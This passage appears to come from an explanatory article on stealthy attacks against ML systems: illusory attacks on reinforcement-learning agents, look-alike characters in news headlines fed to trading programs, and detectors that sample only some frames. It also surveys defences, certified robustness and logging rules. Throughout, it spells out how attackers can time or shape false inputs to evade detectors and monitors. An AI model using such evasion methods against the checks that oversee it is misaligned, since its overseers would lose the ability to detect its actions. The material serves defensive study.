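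Other changes leave nothing unusual in a single input. The attack in *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) shifts the colour or brightness of every pixel in a frame by the same amount. Any one frame looks as if the lighting had changed, so a detector that searches images for strange patterns finds none. Similarly, an altered closing price of 100.50 looks ordinary on its own.

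### Cleaning text before the model reads it

In the headline study, Rizvani and colleagues wrote a module that replaces Cyrillic look-alike letters with the Latin letters they resemble. It undid their own look-alike attack every time and took less than 0.1 seconds per headline. The module doesn't need to detect an attack, because it makes the same replacement whether or not one has occurred.

The module works only on the characters in its list. An attacker could get around it by writing "Goog|e", with a vertical bar in place of the letter l. Replacing every vertical bar with an l would fix this name but damage genuine headlines, such as one the researchers found in their data that uses a bar to separate J.P. Morgan from the rest of the text. They describe this attack but do not report testing the module against it.

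Hidden text causes similar difficulties. Some tools that extract the visible text from a web page omit passages marked as hidden but keep text with a font size of zero. An attacker can also write in a colour almost identical to the background. To catch all of these, a defender could save an image of the page as readers see it and compare its words with those in the code. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store both the image and the code, though they cite work showing that software that reads text from images is also unreliable.

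No cleaning module can help when the visible words are false, as in the AP tweet of 2013.

### Monitors that inspect only some moments

A detector can also miss a brief attack because it never examines the altered input. Suppose a monitor inspects one step in every k, and an attack lasts N steps and starts at a random time. The attack includes an inspected step if it starts on that step or up to N − 1 steps earlier. N of the k possible starting positions therefore lead to an inspection, and the probability is

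N / k, if N is less than k.

If a monitor inspects every kth step and an attack alters N consecutive steps, the monitor always inspects at least one altered step when N is k or more. If a camera runs at 30 frames a second and the monitor checks one frame a second, k is 30. The monitor then has a 10 per cent chance of examining an altered frame in a three-frame attack, and a 40 per cent chance in a 12-frame attack. If the detector recognises only 90 per cent of the altered frames it examines, the chances of detection are 9 and 36 per cent.

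Slow detectors also have to skip frames, even if their owners want to check everything. *AdvIT* takes between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds per check. It can just keep up with 30 frames a second at 0.03 seconds per check, but at 0.4 seconds a single copy can check only one frame in 12. It would then check a frame from a three-frame attack only a quarter of the time.

Video-language models, which answer questions about video, often read only a sample of the frames. If such a model reads 32 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute recording at 30 frames a second, the interval k between sampled frames is about 560 frames. A half-second insertion then has less than a 3 per cent chance of appearing in any of them. This makes the model a poor monitor for another system that reads every frame. When the model is itself the target, the same sampling gives some protection, because a false image between two sampled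 frames has no effect.

Repeated attacks give a monitor more chances to inspect an affected frame. If it checks one frame in 30, it has a 65 per cent chance of inspecting at least one of ten separate three-frame attacks made at random times. But if the checks follow a fixed schedule, an attacker who learns it can fit any attack shorter than 30 frames between them.

The defender can prevent this by inspecting each step at random with probability 1/k. The chance of examining an attack is then

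1 − (1 − 1/k)^N.

With random inspection and a k of 30, the chance of inspecting at least one frame of a three-frame attack is 9.7 per cent, almost the same as with the fixed schedule, and the attacker can no longer predict which frames will go uninspected. However, random inspection misses a 30-frame attack entirely 36 per cent of the time, while the fixed schedule would always inspect one of its frames.

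## Attackers who design the change around the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design a change to evade it, as *FlyTrap* did with PercepGuard. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who tries to evade every possible detector at once by making the false feed statistically similar to a clean one. This attacker targets reinforcement-learning agents and can alter what they observe at every step.

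Earlier attacks on such agents limit the size of each change but ignore how one observation leads to the next. The first version of *Illusory Attacks* (2022) identifies this as their common weakness. If an agent is balancing a pole on a cart, even small false shifts can make the cart seem to jump, and anyone who knows how carts move may notice.

### Limiting the evidence instead of the size

Let P be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in one run on a clean feed, and let Q be the same distribution during an attack. The attacker chooses the attack that

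minimises the victim's expected reward, subject to KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ ε.

This KL divergence averages the log-likelihood ratio over clean runs, while the measure used earlier for detection delays averages it over attacked runs. Both are zero exactly when the two distributions are identical.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with an ε of zero a perfect illusory attack. Any test of the victim's observations raises an alarm equally often with and without such an attack. A detector that raises false alarms in 3 per cent of clean runs catches 3 per cent of these attacks, and a more sensitive threshold raises both rates by the same amount.

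If ε is small but not zero, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits what a detector can achieve in one run:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(ε/2).

With an ε of 0.02, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points. If the attacker repeats the attack over many runs, the evidence accumulates.

### An example with two states

In the paper's simplest example, a system starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim receives a report of the state, chooses one of two actions and gets a reward that depends on the true state. The run then ends.

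The victim's expected return is 1 on a clean feed and 0 if the attacker always reports the wrong state. These figures fit a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and nothing for a wrong action:

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

Always reporting the wrong state swaps the frequencies, so the victim hears "state 1" two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. To keep the frequencies unchanged, the attacker has to turn state 1 into state 2 as often as the reverse. If p and q are the probabilities of misreporting state 1 and state 2, this requires

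p/3 = 2q/3, or q = p/2.

The most harmful choice is to misreport state 1 every time and state 2 half the time. The victim then earns a reward only when the attacker reports state 2 truthfully, and the expected return is

2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The attacker therefore gives up 1/6 of a point for perfect concealment. The value of that concealment depends on how often the attacker plans to act. Always misreporting the state gives an average of about 0.23 units of evidence per run. (Franzmeyer and colleagues report about 0.11, which does not match these probabilities.) At an average run length of 10,000, CUSUM would need about 40 runs to detect it. In a single run, no report is more than twice as probable during the attack as on a clean feed, so an attacker who acts only once gains little from perfect concealment.

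### Results on simulated machines

The divergence is hard to calculate for longer tasks because each false observation can depend on everything the victim has seen and done so far. In *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Jain (2024) extended the exact calculation from one step to two and still reported limitations.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and penalised a simpler quantity. At each step, they predicted the next observation from the previous false observation and the victim's action, then measured the squared difference between that prediction and the false observation the attacker supplied. Penalising this squared residual in effect trained the attacker to pass a prediction test.

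The perfect illusory attack needed no training. The attacker first shows the victim the mirror image of the true starting position, such as a pole leaning left when it leans right. After that, the attacker ignores the real machine and shows the output of a simulator, which starts from the false position and responds to the victim's commands. The simulated runs are physically correct, and mirrored starting positions are equally likely in these tasks, so the false runs have the same distribution as clean ones.

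The researchers tested both attacks on four standard simulated tasks. In Pendulum and CartPole, the agent balances a pendulum or a pole, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper, it makes a robot run or hop. They compared both attacks with SA-MDP, an earlier attack that also learns its changes but limits only their size.

The victim had a detector, published in 2023, that learns from clean runs how the machine normally moves and gives each new observation an anomaly score. A CUSUM test on these scores raised an alarm in about 3 per cent of clean runs. Each cell in the table gives the victim's average return, then the percentage of runs with an alarm. SA-MDP and the trained illusory attack had the same size limit, 0.2 on a scale where the largest normal reading is 1. The perfect attack could make larger changes.

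| Task | Clean feed | SA-MDP | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught nearly all the SA-MDP attacks, but it raised alarms during perfect illusory attacks about as often as when there was no attack, as the theory predicts. Staying hidden limited the damage much more in some environments than in others. The perfect attack reduced the victim's return by 94 per cent in CartPole but only 29 per cent in Hopper.

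With a smaller size limit of 0.05, the detector still caught 76 to 100 per cent of SA-MDP attacks but at most 1.5 per cent of trained illusory attacks. Making the agent itself harder to fool helped little against large changes. At the limit of 0.2, two established methods improved the agent's performance under earlier attacks by only 15 and 8 per cent on average.

The trained attack's 0 per cent detection rate in HalfCheetah is a sign of imperfect imitation, because a feed identical to a clean one would have caused about 31 alarms in the 1,000 runs. The false feed was probably more predictable than a real one, and a detector that also looked for suspiciously small anomaly scores might have caught it. The researchers had also adjusted the trained attack to this detector's sensitivity, so a newer detector might do better against it. However, no detector that relies on the same observations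 could do better against the perfect attack.

The percentages also don't show whether an alarm came in time. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, so a score of about nine under SA-MDP means the pole fell after about nine steps. The researchers counted alarms per run but do not report how long the alarms took. When they adjusted the attackers' scores for detection, they gave an attacker no credit for any run with an alarm, as if every alarm had prevented all the harm.

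### What human observers noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short videos of Pendulum and CartPole to ten graduate-level students who did not know the study's purpose. After watching a clean example, the students marked whether each of 42 videos showed the same system.

Participants marked 34.2 per cent of clean videos as different, compared with 32.4 per cent of those with an illusory attack, 81.4 per cent with SA-MDP and 83.3 per cent with another earlier attack. The percentages fit nine participants better than ten, so one set of answers may be missing. If so, there were 108 judgements each for clean and illusory videos, too few to rule out a real difference of ten percentage points between them.

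The students rejected a third of the clean videos, so the test was difficult even without an attack. The CartPole videos lasted only ten frames, and the researchers added an extra penalty to the illusory attack to keep it from making any single large change. An operator who watches the same machine every day might notice more.

### Few observations, or little evidence in each

An attacker can hide by altering few observations or by leaving little evidence in each one. If N altered observations supply D units of evidence each on average, the total is

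N × D.

A brief attack alters few observations (a small N), while an illusory attack can continue for a whole run because each altered observation leaves little evidence (a small D). Shifting one observation by one standard deviation leaves 0.5 units of evidence. If D is 0.01, the attacker can alter 50 observations for the same total. If D is zero, the total stays zero however many observations the attacker alters.

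*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack called STAR that removes redundant changes, partly to make the attack harder to notice. It is also designed to steer the agent into vulnerable states, so that the remaining changes do more harm.

An attacker can also combine both methods. Suppose a share's daily changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, with rises and falls of any given size equally likely. For one evening, an attacker reverses the change, so a rise of 1.2 per cent becomes a fall of 1.2 per cent. Reversed changes have the same distribution as genuine ones, so the price that evening provides no evidence of an attack, although the error is typically about 3 per cent. The error of 0.5 per cent described earlier provided 0.06 units of evidence because it pushed the price in a fixed direction.

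The evidence comes the next day, when the price returns to its true level and the trading program has already placed its order. The apparent change that day includes twice the movement that the attacker reversed, which supplies 2 units of evidence on average. The attacks in the simulated tasks avoid producing this evidence because the false feed continues until the run ends.

An attacker needs a good model of the feed to match its whole distribution, but can imitate a common glitch by knowing about just one fault. Suppose a data feed accidentally repeats the previous day's price once in every 200 prices, and an attacker sends a repeated price on a chosen evening. A repeat is 200 times as likely under this attack as on a clean feed, which amounts to about 5.3 units of evidence. But the 25,308 prices in the earlier example would include about 127 accidental repeats. The owner would therefore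 have about 128 repeats to investigate, and the prices would not show which one was deliberate.

An attacker's imitation of a glitch works better the more common the glitch is. Using it often exposes the attacker, because ten repeated prices for one share in a year would stand out when the fault normally causes one or two. The imitation also fails if the program already handles the glitch safely, for example by not trading on a repeated price.

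### Stealthy attacks in control theory

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an attacker who changes a controller's commands instead of its observations. The attacker sits between the controller and the machine. The controller receives measurements of the machine's response, but no indication that the command was changed.

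They argue that a small change isn't necessarily stealthy, because a size limit doesn't account for how the machine normally behaves or what the defender tests. They instead propose limiting the information rate I, the average KL divergence per step between the machine's behaviour with and without the attack. This rate replaces the KL divergence in the earlier formula for CUSUM's delay, so halving it doubles the delay.

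Russo and Proutiere simulated two attacks on a controller that manages a warehouse's stock when demand is uncertain. One attack had limited size and the other a limited information rate, and both were set to do similar damage. The attack with the limited information rate took roughly three times as long to detect. Randomness helped the attacker, because a fixed rule for changing commands creates a more recognisable pattern. For a second example, a machine with random disturbances, they proved that the best attack with a Gaussian random component beats the best fixed one.

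This attacker cannot lower the controller's average reward while staying perfectly hidden. The controller receives the machine's true state, and its reward depends only on those states and its own commands, so an attack that leaves the distribution of states and commands unchanged also leaves the average reward unchanged. An illusory attack, by contrast, can do undetectable harm because the victim receives a false state while its reward depends on the true one.

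A defender can use the same mathematics. Russo and Proutiere show how to calculate the lowest value of a close upper bound on I for any given loss, and the owner can use this to compare control policies by how visible they make a damaging attack. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards in one framework. It shows that designing a stealthy attack is a decision problem of the kind reinforcement learning solves, so an attacker can use standard planning methods.

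The information rate describes a long attack better than a brief one, because a slower alarm makes no difference to an attacker who stops after one step.

### What perfect concealment requires

A perfect illusory attack is possible only if the victim cannot predict exactly what it should see. If a machine always starts in the same position and responds to each command in only one way, any false observation reveals the attack. In the experiments, the necessary randomness came from random starting positions.

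The attacker also needs an accurate model of normal behaviour. In the experiments, the attacker had the tasks' own physics simulator, but nobody has an equivalent for a stock market or a busy road. Small errors in the attacker's model may go undetected for some time, since CUSUM can take about 1,800 observations to detect a constant shift of 0.1 standard deviations. The defender would need an equally accurate model to detect such errors.

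Many attackers couldn't send a complete false feed. The simulated attacker replaced every reading and responded to each command immediately. Someone with a projector can add light to a stop sign but cannot replace the whole camera image.

The guarantee covers only information that passes through the attacked channel. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim works out its reward from its own observations, so the reward gives no independent warning. In the two-state example, with the rewards given above, a victim on a clean feed never receives a reward of zero, but during the perfect attack it does in two-thirds of runs. Checking the actual reward just once could therefore expose the attack. A trading program's account balance is a much weaker check, because trades based on good forecasts still often lose money.

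A second sensor can help even if it is unreliable. Suppose the victim in this example also has an independent sensor that reports the true state 90 per cent of the time. The two reports disagree in 10 per cent of runs on a clean feed and in about 63 per cent during the perfect attack. Comparing the reports gives about 0.84 units of evidence per run, so CUSUM would need about 11 runs to detect the attack at an average run length of 10,000. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to control the second sensor too.

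Authentication can detect a false message even when its contents look ordinary. The data source attaches a code to each message, calculated from the message and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for a false price. Each message also needs a date or serial number so that the receiver can reject an old price resent with its valid code. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences alone may not be enough and recommend protecting the observation channels. But authentication does not detect changes made before the source attaches the code. For example, a camera would attach a valid code to an image of a sign projected by an attacker.

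## Limiting and tracing harm when no alarm sounds

A system's owner can limit the damage from a false input without knowing that it is false. The simplest methods make the system react less, or more slowly, to any single input. They do this to genuine inputs too, so the system is less responsive all the time, not just during an attack.

### Waiting for a signal to persist

A persistence rule lets a system act only after the same signal has appeared in k successive steps. It stops any attack that tries to trigger an action but lasts fewer than k steps. In the road tests, a stop sign visible for half a second or less made a Tesla brake. A car that waited a full second would not have reacted, but at 50 kilometres an hour it would travel 14 metres before starting to brake for a real sign.

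The rule is weaker against an attacker who wants to prevent an action. If a program buys only after three buy signals in a row, an attacker can keep it from buying indefinitely by spoiling every third signal. This weakness matters because the most costly headline edits probably worked by preventing a purchase. Requiring three buy signals out of the last five is harder to defeat, because the attacker has to spoil three in every five.

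The rule also has to count separate inputs. The headline program averages sentiment over seven days, so one day of false headlines lowers seven successive averages. A rule that required a low average on three days would treat that one day as a persistent signal.

### Medians

Suppose a program takes the median of five readings, which is the middle value once they are sorted. Four of the readings are clean, at 99.9, 100.0, 100.1 and 100.2. If the fifth is a false 150, the median is 100.1. If it is a false 0, the median is 100.0. No single false value can push the median outside the range of the four clean ones, whereas the 150 would raise the average to about 110.

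If two of five values are false, the median stays within the range of the three clean ones, but three false values let the attacker control the median. For example, readings of 100.0, 100.2, 150, 150 and 150 have a median of 150.

If the five readings are the latest five from one feed, the median responds to real and false changes in the same way. The table shows a value that jumps from 100 to 110 and later returns, and its figures apply whether the jump is real or false.

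| Duration of the jump (steps) | Highest average of five | Highest median of five | Rule requiring three signals in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100 | no action |
| 2 | 104 | 100 | no action |
| 3 | 106 | 110 | acts on the third step |
| 5 or more | 110 | 110 | acts on the third step |

The median removes real events that last one or two steps. If the readings come from a boiler's pressure sensor, the controller never receives a dangerous two-reading spike, and it receives a longer spike two steps late.

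With daily share prices, taking the median adds more error than it removes. If a share's daily changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, the median of its last five closing prices typically differs from the latest true price by more than 1 per cent, which is over twice the error in the false price of 100.50.

Taking the median of five independent sources at the same moment avoids the delay. An attacker then has to alter three feeds at once, and the main cost to the operator is paying for five feeds.

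### Time-weighted averages

A time-weighted average gives each price a weight equal to the time for which it was the latest:

average = (p_1 · Δt_1 + p_2 · Δt_2 + …) / (Δt_1 + Δt_2 + …),

where price p_i was current for a time Δt_i. If the price is 100 for 59 minutes and a false 110 for one minute, the hourly average is 100.17. Weighting by time also stops an attacker from gaining influence by sending more messages. Suppose the feed delivers 59 genuine prices, one a minute, and the attacker sends 100 false ones in the remaining minute. A simple average of all 159 prices would be 106.3, but the time-weighted average would still be 100.17.

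Averaging reduces the effect of a brief change but sets no limit on it. A false price of 1,000 for one minute would raise the hourly average from 100 to 115, so the owner also needs to cap extreme values. The average also lags behind real changes, reflecting only half of a lasting jump after 30 minutes.

Even a much smaller error can change a decision near a threshold. The headline program's seven-day average did not prevent the losses in that experiment.

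### Limiting how much one input can change an action

In the earlier threshold example, look-alike characters lowered the program's combined score from 0.0055 to 0.0048, which cancelled the whole purchase. If the position instead grew in proportion to the score and reached full size at 0.010, the same edit would reduce it only from 55 to 48 per cent of full size. However, the program would trade whenever the score moved, which would raise its trading costs, and it would also act on weak signals.

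The owner can also cap the change in each step. If u_t is the position at step t, the rule is

|u_t − u_{t−1}| ≤ c,

so the position can move by at most N × c during an attack of N steps. With a cap of $20,000 a day, one false input cannot sell more than $20,000 of a $100,000 holding. But if the owner has a good reason to sell and the share is falling by 2 per cent a day, selling in stages costs about $3,800 more than selling everything at once.

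These limits reduce the first error but don't remove the later effects of having less cash or different shares. A cash reserve would help the program return to its intended holdings once its inputs were clean. But the reserve earns little, and keeping a tenth of the capital idle would have cut the headline program's 19.22 per cent return by roughly 1.9 points.

### Authenticated feeds

A message authentication code with a serial number stops the attacker in *The Ephemeral Threat*, who changes a price between the broker and the program. Unlike averaging prices, it doesn't weaken the program's response to genuine ones, and checking it takes far less than a millisecond. The code doesn't protect against false content sent by the source itself, as with the AP tweet.

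The owner also has to decide what the program does when a code is invalid. If it stops trading, an attacker can halt it by corrupting messages. If it continues with the last valid price, an attacker can keep it trading on an old one. A reasonable compromise is to use the last valid price for a limited time and then stop trading.

The type of code affects what the owner can prove later. With a shared secret key, both the broker and the owner can produce a valid code, so a stored message does not prove to a third party which of them wrote it. With a digital signature, only the broker's private key can produce the code, and anyone can check it.

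### Guarantees for a whole sequence of decisions

The methods above limit particular errors but do not guarantee a final result. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a guarantee for agents that make many decisions in a row. The agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting on it. The attacker may choose each change after seeing everything so far, but has a total budget B for the whole run:

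√(‖ε_1‖² + ‖ε_2‖² + …) ≤ B,

where ‖ε_t‖ is the Euclidean length of the change at step t. The attacker can therefore alter one observation by B, four by B/2 each, or 16 by B/4 each.

Let p be the probability that the noisy agent reaches a chosen total reward on a clean feed. Under any attack within the budget, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 95 per cent, the guarantee is 74 per cent when B equals σ and 36 per cent when B is twice σ.

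The proof relies on a classic result about the most powerful statistical test. The agent sees each observation only after noise is added. If even the best test can hardly distinguish altered noisy observations from clean ones, the alterations can't change the agent's results much. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on the first observation. The guarantee therefore fully covers one-step attacks. In their experiments, it also covers altered frames that stay in the agent's memory and affect several later decisions.

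For a trading program, the noise could be random errors of 0.5 per cent in every price. If the program had a 95 per cent chance of making a profit with this noise, it would still have at least a 74 per cent chance after an attacker changed one price by 0.5 per cent. With ten such changes, the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 6 per cent. The owner would also have to feed the program wrong prices every day, which might cost more than the attack.

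In tests on a one-point game of Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what unprotected agents earned under attack. The method failed on a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The formula allows for the possibility that one change affects every later point, but each point in Pong depends only slightly on the last. A trading program whose holdings remain different after an attack may be closer to this worst case.

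Later work keeps a total budget but tries to improve the guarantee. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports tighter bounds for larger budgets and adds a version that limits the sum of the absolute changes. It also reports that too much noise lowers the reward. Earlier guarantees fell quickly as the budget grew and were well below the reward without noise. To reduce both weaknesses, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train the agent to prefer its best action by a wider margin, so that a small change is less likely to reverse its choice. This raised the guaranteed reward by up to a factor of two.

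The budgets are also small compared with many real attacks. In Pong, the training method of Wang and colleagues helped most with total budgets of about 11 to 64 brightness levels. If an attacker spread 64 levels evenly over the 7,056 pixels of one frame, each pixel would change by less than one level out of 255. A false object that changed 100 pixels by 100 levels each would have a size of 1,000 by the same measure. The guarantee is therefore not useful against a phantom stop sign. It does not apply to look-alike characters either, because text has no comparable measure of distance.

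*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) is the most recent version, and is for owners who want to avoid very bad results as well as a low average. The main tests used total attack budgets between 0 and 1, in the units of each task's observations. The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, which Kumar and colleagues had proved to be the worst case for their own guarantee.

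Moderately cautious training raised the guarantee, but too much caution lowered it. In one task, an agent decides when to repair a machine. A cautious agent repairs it earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change the decision, but an overcautious agent wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

### A loss that does not appear in the accounts

If these measures fail, the owner of a program that still makes a profit may never notice, because the only loss is the extra return that clean inputs would have produced. Rizvani and colleagues call this the "counterfactual margin".

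Suppose a program's annual returns have a standard deviation of 15 per cent. The average loss of 3.7 percentage points from look-alike characters is then about a quarter of one standard deviation, well within ordinary variation. Even if the same loss recurred every year and the owner knew the expected return exactly, it would take about 66 years for the average return to fall two standard errors below that level.

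The worst loss in the experiment, 17.7 points, is about 1.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would cause a shortfall at least that large in about one year in eight.

Comparing the program with a similar one removes some of the effect of market movements. But if the difference between their annual returns has a standard deviation of 5 points, a loss of 3.7 points is only about three-quarters of that, so the owner has to look for the false input itself.

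### Replaying the decision with a clean input

Paired replay can measure the loss if a clean copy of the input exists. The owner first reruns the program with the inputs it received at the time. This run should reproduce the live program's orders. If it doesn't, the records are incomplete and any comparison with the clean copy is unreliable. If the orders match, the owner replaces the suspect input with the clean copy, reruns the program and compares the results.

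An owner who doesn't know which input to suspect can compare every stored input with a later copy from another source and replay those that differ. The headline study tested roughly 8,000 combinations of attack, company and day, so a few dozen replays should be practical.

Comparing the runs after a day, a week and a month helps separate the direct cost of the changed decision from the luck of later trades. The replay assumes the program's orders were too small to move market prices.

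Language models can make the rerun harder, because the company that operates the model may have withdrawn the old version, or the model may give the same headline a slightly different score each time. If the owner stored every score, the rerun needs a new score only for the clean version of the suspect headline and can reuse the stored scores for the others.

Replaying a car's recordings can show whether the software would have braked without the false sign. But the replay can only be short, because if the car had kept moving, its camera would have recorded different images from then on. The owner would need a simulator to work out what would have happened next.

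### What the owner has to keep

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact raw input, such as a price message or the code of a web page | To repeat the original decision and find look-alike characters |
| The rendered page, as a reader would see it | To find text that was in the code but not visible |
| The source and time of receipt | To find the matching clean copy and the point where the two diverged |
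| The model version, settings and any random seed | To reproduce the model's output |
| Holdings, cash and running averages before the decision | To start the replay from the same position |
| The model's output and the action | To check that the replay matches what happened |

When a vendor supplies the news, only the vendor has some of these records. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that vendors record the source and retrieval time of each headline and disclose how they clean the text.

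Keeping only corrected historical data destroys the evidence. Suppose a broker sends a false closing price of 100.50 and the archive later lists 100.00. If the owner overwrites the false price with the corrected one, both runs of the paired replay use 100.00, and the measured loss is zero. The only clue left is that the rerun places an order the live program never placed, which looks like a software fault. The owner needs both prices, the corrected one for retraining and the received one for investigation.

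Text takes up little storage. Saving 100 kilobytes of page code for each of the 6,012 headlines in the look-alike test would take about 0.6 gigabytes. Video at 5 megabits a second takes up 54 gigabytes a day, and the compression may remove a faint adversarial pattern. A car could instead keep uncompressed frames only from the few seconds before each sudden stop.

An attacker who can alter the feed may also be able to alter the log. To guard against this, the owner can calculate a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record, and send it to a separate system as soon as the input arrives. The owner can then use the hash to detect later tampering, but not to recover a lost input.

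### Logging rules and their dates

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain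 the three logging articles.

Even then, a log could satisfy Article 12 without containing enough for a paired replay. The article requires a record of relevant events but specifically mentions input data only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. The costliest headline attack came in the first month of a 14-month simulation, so an owner who kept logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence before the final result was known.

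The EU AI Act does not list share trading as a high-risk use. Financial firms in the EU are covered by a separate digital resilience law, DORA, which has applied since January 2025 and requires them to protect the authenticity and integrity of their data. Dumbris (2026), in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved*, lists DORA among the rules that the delay to Article 12 did not affect. But DORA covers computer security in general and does not specifically require a firm to keep every price or headline its trading model received.
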